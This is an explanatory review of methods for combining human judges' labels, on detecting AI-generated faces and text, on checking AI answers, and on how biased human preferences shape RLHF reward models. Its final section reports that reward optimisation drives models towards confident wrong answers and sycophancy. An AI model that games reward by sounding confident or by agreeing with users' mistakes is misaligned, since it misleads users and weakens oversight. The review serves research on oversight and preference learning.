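The method can overturn a majority on a particular item. In the lecture's example, an expert who is right 92% of the time calls an item positive. A biased annotator, who calls half of all positive items negative, and another who answers at random both call it negative. With these figures, the item has about a 93% probability of being positive.

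But the method can discount the majority on a few items only because it starts by treating the majority's answers as correct. Suppose five judges are each right 30% of the time on every item, independently of one another. Their majority is right on only 16% of the items. Each judge agrees with that majority about 75% of the time, so step 2 estimates each judge's accuracy at about 75%. With enough items, further rounds bring the estimate to 70% instead of the true 30%, and most of the labels stay wrong.

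Researchers rule out the mirror image, in which right and wrong answers are swapped, by assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three common versions of this assumption: every judge is at least 50% accurate, the average judge is, or one named judge is. The last is the least demanding. If the named judge is better than chance, researchers can use that judge's answers to detect that everyone else is usually wrong.

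Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, replace the majority vote with a different starting point but need a similar assumption. They divide the judges into three groups and compare how the groups' answers vary together. This identifies the categories but not which label belongs to each, so they assume that each group, on average, gives the right label more often than any particular wrong one, though individual judges can still be worse than chance. The method can therefore detect a few reversed judges in a good crowd, but it can't detect that the crowd as a whole is reversed.

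Dawid and Skene's model also treats all items of the same kind as equally difficult, an assumption Han and colleagues call typically erroneous. Their model gives each item its own difficulty, so it allows for items that most judges get wrong. But an image that most judges call real could be an easy real image or a very difficult fake, and the votes give little evidence about which it is. Han and colleagues advise developers to train models on the estimated probability of each label instead of a single best label. Those probabilities preserve uncertainty where judges disagree, but they won't show any doubt about a fake that nearly everyone calls real.

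### Weighting judges by skill

A researcher who knows how accurate each judge is can do better. For two equally likely answers, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best possible rule gives a judge with accuracy p the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and chooses the answer with the larger total. The proof assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. The formula comes from multiplying odds. A judge who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to give an answer when it is right as when it is wrong, so that judge's vote multiplies the odds in its favour by four. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

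| Judge's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | +2.20 |
| 70% | +0.85 |
| 55% | +0.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 45% | −0.20 |
| 31% | −0.80 |

A judge with accuracy below 50% gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite answer. Suppose two judges with 31% accuracy and one with 60% accuracy all say an image is real. Their weights add up to about −1.19, which makes the image 77% likely to be fake.

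Ai and colleagues assume that no judge does worse than chance, and suggest excluding any who do. When there are only two possible answers, excluding a reliably wrong judge wastes the information in that judge's votes.

The weight of a judge's "fake" answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, so a 31% success rate on fakes does not by itself justify a negative weight. The two judges compared earlier each caught 31% of fakes, but they wrongly flagged 40% and 25% of real items. Their weights are therefore −0.25 and +0.22, and only the first judge's "fake" answers should be reversed.

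### How many known answers a reversal takes

To estimate these weights directly, a researcher needs items with known answers. With about 380 items, a test at the usual 95% level has about a 50% chance of detecting a judge whose true accuracy is 45% rather than 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 items. Larger departures from 50% need far fewer items, and about 50 give an 80% chance of detecting a judge who is right 31% of the time.

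Ai and colleagues avoid this drawback by estimating judges' accuracy from how often they agree. They tested the approach on four language models, each from a different family. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 89.3% for a majority vote. On the questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17% of the time and their best method 25%.

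At most two of the four models could be right on such a question, so majority voting could be right only through a tie-break. Much of the gain therefore probably came from favoring the stronger models when votes split evenly. The method did little to correct clear majorities that were wrong, and it could not have detected models that were mostly wrong, because it assumes there are none.

### Why a reversal can stop working

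Giving a judge a negative weight, which reverses their verdicts, helps only while the judge keeps making the same mistake. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, the same judges faced GPT-4.5 under two prompts. They correctly picked the human in 27% of games when the prompt gave the model a slang-heavy persona, and in 64% when the prompt was plain. A researcher who learned from the persona games to reverse the verdicts would raise accuracy there to 73%, but would cut it to 36% by doing the same in the plain-prompt games.

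The known-answer items therefore have to resemble the items the judges will label, in both subject and the model that produced them. Training the judges can also make their old weights obsolete, as it could for the people whose accuracy on generated faces rose from below chance to about chance.

Abstaining is more cautious than reversing. In Karge's theoretical model, judges get feedback on a series of practice tasks, then vote only if they are confident enough that their accuracy exceeds 50%. A judge who starts with no view of their own ability and gets three of five tasks right would be about 65% confident of this, so they would vote if the required confidence were 50% but abstain if it were 75%.

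If the content changes, wrongly reversing a judge's votes adds errors, whereas the panel loses some information if the judge abstains. But Karge assumes that each judge's accuracy is fixed and that all the tasks come from the same source. The judges also learn only their overall accuracy, so someone who is right on most items would still vote on the misleading ones.

### The surprisingly popular answer

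The methods so far depend on telling better judges from worse ones. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) instead ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. This can work even for a single question.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 82% of people will agree. The other 35 say no and predict that 62% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 82% + 0.35 × 62% = 75%, which leaves 25% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 35% of the votes, it is the surprisingly popular answer.

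The rule works here because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't. People who think it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explained that the problem comes from some evidence being widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups, not from noise.

The formal argument involves two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% of people say it is. If it were the capital, 90% would say so. People know both figures but not which world they are in, so they predict a "yes" vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, so "yes" must get fewer votes than predicted, and "no", the right answer, must get more. Prelec and colleagues prove that for two-option questions, the right answer always gets more votes than predicted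 if the crowd is very large, people reason ideally and not everyone already gives the right answer.

They also prove that votes and confidence ratings together cannot guarantee the right answer, even with ideal reasoners. Their proof includes two hypothetical questions:

| | "No" is correct | "Yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
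| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |

Any rule that uses only the first three rows gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because "yes" is less popular than predicted on one and more popular on the other.

### How well the rule works in practice

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% on US state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The researchers deliberately included many misleading questions in both sets. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, and they chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in pilot tests. The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

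Art professionals and students judged whether each of 90 modern works was worth more than $30,000. Because expensive works are rare, people leaned towards low prices. The average professional had about a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, while a majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

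Later tests used events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the rule to 256 American football games. Lee and colleagues reported in a corrigendum that a coding error had affected the results for people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, so the original figures for that group are unreliable.

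Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three further tests in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* They identified experts by a knowledge quiz as well as by self-rating.

| Events and people | One person | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| 216 football games, high quiz scorers | 55% | 59% | 60% |
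| 110 US election races, everyone | 61% | 79% | 80% |
| 110 US election races, self-rated experts | 68% | 77% | 72% |
| 110 US election races, high quiz scorers | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 62% | 66% | 67% |

Among people with tested knowledge, the rule beat majority voting each time, but only by two to seven correct predictions. It gave no consistent benefit to other groups. The low score for self-rated experts on the elections may partly reflect the group's small size. Individuals in this group were about as accurate as high quiz scorers, but each race had only about seven of their predictions, compared with about 26 from high quiz scorers.

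The rule also performs poorly with language models. Ai and colleagues used past answers to calculate how each model's answer predicts the others', instead of asking the models for predictions. Under their assumptions, which include independent errors and no judge performing below chance, the rule has a smaller expected advantage than majority voting. In a simulation with four judges whose accuracies ranged from 60% to 90%, the rule was right 80% of the time and the majority 85%. Ai and colleagues suggest that models share less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people.

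Prelec and colleagues' proof covers questions with two options, and they need a more elaborate rule for questions with more. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to rankings, such as ordering several chatbot answers from best to worst. Asking judges to predict how often others will choose each possible ranking is impractical, because even five answers can be ordered in 120 ways.

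### Why the rule may fail on generated faces

None of these tests used AI-generated content. The rule might not correct the reversal on faces, because it depends on people knowing roughly how others would vote on each kind of face. Suppose judges expect people to call 70% of photographs and 40% of generated faces human. A judge who is unsure about a particular face might predict that 55% of people will call it human.

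Participants in Miller and colleagues' study in fact judged 66% of generated faces and 51% of photographs to be human. "Human" would therefore be more popular than predicted for a typical generated face, and "artificial" would be more popular than predicted for a typical photograph. The rule would get both wrong, while a majority vote would get the photograph right.

Art professionals gave more "expensive" votes to expensive works than to cheap ones, but too few for a majority, so moving the threshold fixes that kind of error. It can't fix the error on faces, because generated faces get more "human" votes than real ones. Predictions of others' votes would help only if enough people knew that generated faces tend to look more human to others. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the evidence available to people is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

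### Choosing better judges

It may be simpler to find people who don't make the mistake. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used 300 English non-fiction articles, half written by professional writers and half generated by models from 2024 from the same headlines.

Four people who did not use language models for writing judged the first 60 articles. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. A fifth person, who edited AI-generated text daily, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience to that fifth person, and these five experts judged all 300 articles without training or feedback.

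| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 95.7% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 99.7% |

The majority was wrong on one of 300 articles. With five independent judges of these accuracies, we would expect the majority to be wrong on one or two, so the experts' errors overlapped little, if at all. Russell and colleagues found that the experts relied on different clues. One noticed the names that models tend to give fictional people, another noticed whether quotations sounded natural, and another noticed how well the article flowed.

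Individual skill can disappear quickly. Expert 3 caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those from o1-pro, a newer reasoning model. When o1-pro was told to avoid common signs of AI writing, Expert 3 caught none of its 30 articles. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. They called almost everything in that last batch human, so their overall accuracy on it was 48%, which is about chance and doesn't show that their judgment had reversed.

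The majority still classified all 60 articles in the last batch correctly, because the other four experts did not depend on the same cue. If two of them had depended on it as heavily, the panel would have missed nearly all the AI articles.

The researchers picked their first expert after seeing the results of the first batch, which could have inflated the panel's score. But the panel made only one error on the 240 articles that followed, so selection doesn't explain its accuracy. Because the study had only five experts, it is better evidence that excellent judges exist than that experience with language models reliably produces them. A developer recruiting such people for another task would still need some known answers to check that their experience helps.

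### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs besides votes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene's model | An assumption that judges are better than chance on average, or that one named judge is | Most judges are wrong overall, or most are wrong on the same items |
| Skill weights, including reversal | Known answers to similar items, often hundreds per judge | The content or the judges change, or judges make the same errors |
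| Abstention by unreliable judges | Feedback on similar items | Judges who do well overall vote on items that mislead them |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Predictions from people who know roughly how others would vote in each case | Too few people hold the decisive evidence, or people misread a cue without knowing it |
| Selected judges | A test with known answers, or a type of experience shown to predict skill | New content defeats their cues, and most of the panel shares those cues |

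## Does more time help or hurt?

Extra time helps when it brings a judge new evidence that points towards the right answer, but it can make them wrong more often if they spend it weighing the same misleading cue. Experiments that varied how long people looked at fakes have mostly found that more time helps. But people who spent about 20 minutes checking each of an AI model's answers grew more confident in the wrong ones.

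### Gathering evidence that points the wrong way

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with a drift-diffusion model. The judge keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for the right answer and falls with evidence for the wrong one. When the total reaches +A or −A, the judge stops and gives the matching answer. The bound, A, is therefore the amount of evidence the judge wants before answering. Each second of looking moves the total by v on average, with random variation of size s. The judge is right with probability

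accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vA/s²))

A judge who demands more evidence is slower, and is more accurate if v is positive but less accurate if v is negative. Relying on a reversed cue, such as the good proportions that people take as a sign of a real face, makes v negative. The table uses s = 1.

| Bound (A) | Average time | Accuracy if v = +0.5 | Accuracy if v = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 seconds | 62% | 38% |
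| 1 | 0.9 seconds | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.0 seconds | 88% | 12% |

Raising the bound has the same effect as adding judges to a panel, and it can likewise improve overall accuracy while reducing accuracy on misleading items. If v is −0.5 for a fifth of the items (the misleading ones) and +0.5 for the rest, raising the bound from 0.5 to 2 increases overall accuracy from 57% to 73% but reduces accuracy on the misleading items from 38% to 12%.

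The formula assumes that the evidence favors the same answer however long the judge looks, but in practice later evidence may differ. Suppose an experimenter fixes the viewing time, and the judge answers according to the sign of the total when time runs out. If v stays at −0.5, accuracy is 31% after one second and 16% after four. If v is −0.5 for the first second and +0.5 afterward, accuracy rises from 31% after one second to 50% after two and 69% after four. Whether more time helps depends on what the judge finds later, which only an experiment can show.

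### Longer looks at faces and photographs

The largest such experiment, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), ran on a public website in 2024. Visitors saw both real photographs of people and images generated by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly chose how long to show each new one.

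| Viewing time | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | no clear further gain |
| 20 seconds | 82% | no clear further gain |

Accuracy rose on generated images without falling on real ones, so more time must have made people better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these figures, rose from about 1.2 at one second to about 1.7 at 20 seconds.

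Some images fooled most people after one second of viewing but not after 20. Accuracy rose from 27% to 70% on one image and from 44% to 82% on another. Kamali and colleagues picked these as examples, so they don't show how common such changes are. The gain from unlimited time was largest, at 18%, for images with objects that could not work in reality, such as a guitar with slack strings. It was 11% for images with anatomical flaws, which are often visible immediately.

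The paper also reports that the share of generated images that people identified "below random chance" fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds, and stayed at 17% with unlimited time. Its discussion says people misjudged these images at rates consistent with guessing, which is more plausible. If accuracy had been below 50% on 43% of the images, it would have had to average at least about 89% on the rest to reach the overall 72%, and the researchers had already removed images with accuracy above 90%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more time makes many difficult images easier, but weak evidence about images that people reliably get wrong.

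A much smaller study suggests that more time may not help with StyleGAN faces, the kind that produced the reversals described earlier. In *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), 38 people saw faces for between 17 milliseconds and one second. They correctly identified only about 7% of StyleGAN faces, and their accuracy fell as viewing time increased. They correctly identified about 20% of face-swapped images, in which software had put one person's face on another, and did better with longer views.

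That is what the model predicts for a reversed cue, but a clearer view could also have made people more inclined to answer "real" in general, which would lower accuracy on fakes without any change in sensitivity. Participants called 7% of StyleGAN faces fake and fewer than 17% of real images fake, so the rate for StyleGAN faces may or may not be lower than the rate for real ones. No one looked for longer than a second, so the study can't show what careful inspection would do.

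A forced choice avoids response bias. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019), in *More human than human*, showed people a photograph of a real face beside one of a person in a very realistic mask. People chose wrongly 33% of the time when they had half a second, and 20% of the time when they had as long as they liked. These figures come from two experiments with 120 people each, so time may not explain the whole difference. Even with half a second, people did well above chance, so the evidence they had already favored the correct answer.

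### Replays and long sessions

Video studies have often given people plenty of time without testing whether it helped. In *DF26* (2026), viewers could replay each clip up to ten times but recognised only 53% of the fakes, compared with 70% and 75% in two older collections. They called 24% of the real clips fake, so they could tell real clips from fakes to some extent, but the replays did not make the newest fakes easy to spot.

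When Hashmi and colleagues showed people the same videos again, they improved mostly by catching more fakes, and they called real videos fake about as often as before. But everyone had learned the right answers by then, so the study cannot separate the effect of another look from that of feedback. Jones and Bergen's longer Turing tests have a similar problem, because the model changed along with the time limit.

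More time per item can also mean a longer session. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. People did worse when the target was around four seconds or less per pair. They also did worse as the session went on, whatever the time pressure, and increasingly answered that the faces matched. A developer who gives judges twice as long for each item may therefore need to give them fewer items.

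### Why slow answers can be better or worse

When people choose their own pace, slower answers can be either more or less accurate than quick ones. In Pavão's online game, quick answers were barely better than guesses and slower ones were more accurate. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was really the named person. Their wrong answers took 11.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.3 seconds for their right ones.

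The drift-diffusion model can produce both patterns. Some people set a higher bound than others, which makes them slower and, if the evidence points the right way, more accurate. Items also differ in how strong their evidence is. With a bound of 1 and noise s = 1, a judge takes 0.8 seconds on average and is right 88% of the time if the drift rate v is 1, but takes 1.0 seconds and is right 60% of the time if v is 0.2. Slow answers are more often wrong because they tend to come from hard items, but giving the judge less time on those items would lower accuracy further.

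The response times in Gray and colleagues' study of generated faces are just as hard to interpret. When people judged single faces, those who took longer did no better if they were untrained, but among trained controls slower people did better (r = 0.32), perhaps because they now knew which flaws to look for. When people judged pairs of faces, the untrained volunteers were the only group in which slower people did significantly better.

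### Thinking longer about whether someone is lying

In lie detection, people often have nothing new to examine once a recording ends, so extra time only lets them think longer. *Do Not Think Carefully?* describes a dispute over whether this thinking makes their judgments less accurate. One group of researchers reported that people detected lies better without conscious deliberation, but another study did not replicate the result.

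*Can lies be detected unconsciously?* found no benefit from deliberation either. In both of its experiments, people who answered immediately scored highest and those who thought consciously first scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. The paper suggests that people may make up their minds while they watch, in which case thinking afterward would make little difference. They may also struggle to remember many similar details long enough to weigh them.

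Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* how deliberation could lower accuracy. Distrust may lead people to think harder and so rely more on their conscious beliefs about how liars behave, many of which are false. In the model's terms, they would be collecting more evidence from a reversed or useless cue.

Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, takes the opposite view, that people detect lies better through effortful, disciplined thought than through intuition, partly because active thought can overcome the default of believing others. The two positions are compatible if disciplined thought means looking for better evidence, such as a fact that contradicts the story, and undisciplined thought means studying the speaker's face for longer. But the experiments on deliberation do not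 test that distinction.

### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

People who check AI answers can usually look things up, so extra time should help them more than it would help someone studying a face. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers in the UK. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had reworded or written them so that a search would not turn up the answer directly.

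For each question, participants went through four steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each option was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75% were correct.
3. They stated their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave final probabilities.

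Half of the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4, in the form of six questions to look into for each answer.

On average, the research helped. Among participants without guidance, it roughly doubled the odds they gave the correct option, beyond the gain from reading GPT-4's answer. From start to finish, their average probability for the correct option rose from the equivalent of about 54% to 79%.

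Yet their final answers were right only 74% of the time, or 73% with guidance. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours of research.

Research moved people closer to the truth on average, but further from it on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. The evidence they gathered tended to favour GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they became more confident in it either way. The research still had some value, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong.

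### Was it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to neglect signs that it isn't. Many participants said they trusted GPT-4 more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One, who struggled with a legal question, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

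A judge who looks for errors and finds none can have good reason to become more confident. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer, and research would expose 40% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the research finds no error, the judge should become 83% sure. But the research will miss 60% of wrong answers, so a sensible judge who is wrong will often become more confident.

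But a sensible judge would lose all confidence in the other 40% of wrong answers, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall, in this example from 75% to 50%. In the experiment it rose. Participants may have read too much into finding nothing, or found material that seemed to support the wrong option. They may also have given GPT-4's answers too little credit at first and caught up during the research. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. A group that did its research before seeing the answer would have helped.

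### Why the guidance did not help

The guidance produced no significant benefit on any of the three measures the researchers chose in advance. In the first wave of 67 participants, people did slightly worse with guidance than without it (72% against 74%), and the second wave of 39 showed no significant difference. Guidance made people trust GPT-4 less when it was right, without making them more sceptical when it was wrong.

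Poor guidance is a likely reason, and better guidance might have worked. For each of the 12 wrong answers, an expert judged whether GPT-4's six suggested questions would help a non-expert find the mistake. At least one always seemed useful, but on average only 39% did, and many would have taken a long time to research properly.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple methods and two-option questions, and are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Confirmation bias may matter less when the judges are experts or the answers are easier to check. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Deferring to a stronger model would be right more often, but its remaining mistakes might be harder for a non-expert to find.

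### Longer conversations and lower accuracy

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had given more hopeful results. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information.

Recchia and colleagues analyzed transcripts of 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. People who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 0.93), and five extra turns with about 30% lower odds. People did best when they asked the model nothing. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

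Longer conversations with the model can end in less accurate answers even when talking to it helps. People who already know an answer have little reason to discuss it, so long conversations tend to be about hard questions. Suppose people are right on 85% of easy questions before they ask anything, and one message raises that to 90%. On hard questions they start at 40%, and six messages raise that to 60%. Accuracy rises in both cases, but it is still 30 points lower after the long conversations than after the short ones.

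Recchia and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion. They say part of the success may have come from a simple strategy in which people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. When the person and the model can correctly answer different questions, this strategy can do better than either one alone, even if the person never spots a mistake in the model's answers. The advantage shrinks as the model becomes able to answer more of the questions the person can.

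Results on the other test in the experiment fit this account. Its questions were about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full, so they could rarely know the answer beforehand. On this test, the number of turns had no significant relationship with accuracy. To find out how longer conversations affect accuracy, a researcher would have to assign their length at random, as Kamali and colleagues did with viewing times.

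### What makes a check worth the time

Searching online does not reliably expose false claims. Across five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that looking up false news can make people more likely to believe it (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). By contrast, the 104 participants in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found misleading videos less credible after searching, and their average rating for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The effect of searching may depend on what people find. Corrections of well-known COVID-19 claims were widely available, while a search about an obscure or recent story may mostly return pages that repeat it.

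A check is most useful when a wrong answer can fail it, however persuasive the answer looks. Suppose 90% of judges accept a piece of faulty code after reading it. If they reread it and rely on the same impression, about 90% will still accept it. If they run a test that catches half of such faults, only 45% will. The test also takes time, but it adds evidence that does not depend on how the code looks.

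Arguments for the other side may also help, because they draw a judge's attention to evidence they would otherwise miss. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model, and half of them first read model-written arguments for both options. Those who did not read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who did were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Recchia and colleagues (2025) also report that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

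Developers can test whether longer deadlines would help their own judges by randomly assigning time limits on items with known answers. They should compare the results separately for ordinary and misleading items. They could also ask some judges to do their research before seeing the model's answer, so that the answer can't influence what they look for.

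## What does a model learn from preferences that are systematically wrong?

A model trained on people's choices learns whatever predicts those choices. Random mistakes slow the learning, but the better answer still gets more votes. If judges share a bias, the model learns the bias as if it were part of what makes an answer good, and further training can make the favoured behaviour far more common than one would expect from the judges' votes.

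### How choices become rewards

Most preference learning relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit a reward model by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

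The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes. When two answers differ in quality by 1, a judge picks the worse one 27% of the time. But the model assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the size of that difference.

### Why random flips do limited harm

Suppose judges also click the wrong button at rate e, whatever the two answers are. The record shows a preference for A if a judge prefers A and clicks correctly, which has probability (1 − e)P, or prefers B and misclicks, which has probability e(1 − P). Together these give

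recorded preference = e + (1 − 2e)P

If each label is flipped with probability e and the true preference is P, the recorded preference differs from ½ by (1 − 2e)(P − ½). As long as e is below ½, the flips pull every preference towards ½ but never past it, so the ranking doesn't change.

The table shows the effect on a pair with a true reward gap of 2. The last column, 1/(1 − 2e)², is how many times more comparisons a developer needs to find out which of two nearly equal answers people prefer.

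| Labels flipped | Recorded preference for the better answer | Fitted reward gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 73% | 1.0 | 2.8× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Image classifiers show a similar robustness. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to read handwritten digits with 100 random labels for every correct one, and the best network read more than 90% of new digits correctly. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so the correct digit received about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit received about ten. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with K classes, certain networks can tolerate any rate of such noise below (K − 1)/K.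 With two classes the limit is one half, as it is for flipped preferences.

These results don't carry over to systematic error. Rolnick and colleagues let the noise depend on an image's true class but not on the image itself, and the correct label had to remain the most common one. But people's errors depend on the item. All five reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study mistook some generated crisis clips for real ones, so those clips received no correct labels. A network trained on many such clips would learn to call them real.

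Even inconsistent answers may not be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that people's inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. This does not establish which verdicts were right. Some of the movement could also come from random answers, which pull an average towards the middle of the scale.

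### What a shared bias does to the reward

Suppose judges reward a confident tone as well as correctness, with correctness worth 1 and a confident tone worth 1.5. A confident wrong answer then gets a reward of 1.5 and a hesitant right answer gets 1, so judges prefer the wrong answer σ(0.5), or about 62%, of the time.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Reward gap | Judges who choose the right answer |
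|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Hesitant | +2.5 | 92% |
| Confident | Confident | +1.0 | 73% |
| Hesitant | Hesitant | +1.0 | 73% |
| Hesitant | Confident | −0.5 | 38% |

More data only makes this estimate more precise. Going from 100 to 10,000 judgments of the last kind of pair cuts the standard error of the 62% from about 5 percentage points to half a point, but leaves the wrong answer ahead.

If the four kinds of pair are equally common, each judge chooses the right answer 69% of the time. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly gives the higher score to the answer judges usually prefer, so it is right on 75% of pairs. Like a very large panel, it is right more often than an individual judge but wrong on every pair of the last kind. Testing it on more votes from the same judges would not reveal these errors, because no model could predict those votes better.

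### Why optimisation enlarges the bias

After fitting a reward model, developers usually train a language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(k × reward)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that, for some question, the starting model gives the confident wrong answer 30% of the time and the hesitant right answer 70% of the time.

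| Optimisation strength (k) | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

The judges preferred the wrong answer only 62% of the time, but a strongly optimised model almost always gives it. This happens because the reward gap between two answers reflects how often judges favour one over the other, while optimisation trains the model to get as much reward as possible.

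The same thing happens in best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The confident wrong answer wins if it appears at least once, which happens 76% of the time with four answers and 99.7% with 16.

If the model could also give a confident right answer, optimisation would favour that answer, because its reward is 2.5. The harm therefore occurs mainly on questions where sounding confident is easier for the model than being right.

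Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured this enlargement with an arbitrary feature. They ended each chatbot answer with a first name associated with a gender and a race, then simulated 60 judges who, on average, favoured certain names. When two answers differed only in the name, the one with a name associated with Black people won about 67% of the time. They then trained language models on the comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. The smaller of their two main models signed with such names 52% of the time before training and 99% afterwards.

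### Agreement with the user's mistakes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes, even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived when optimisation increases it. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(k × reward) among those answers, m₀ the average among answers that correct the user, and m the average over all answers. The ideal trained model's rate of agreement then changes by

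p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m

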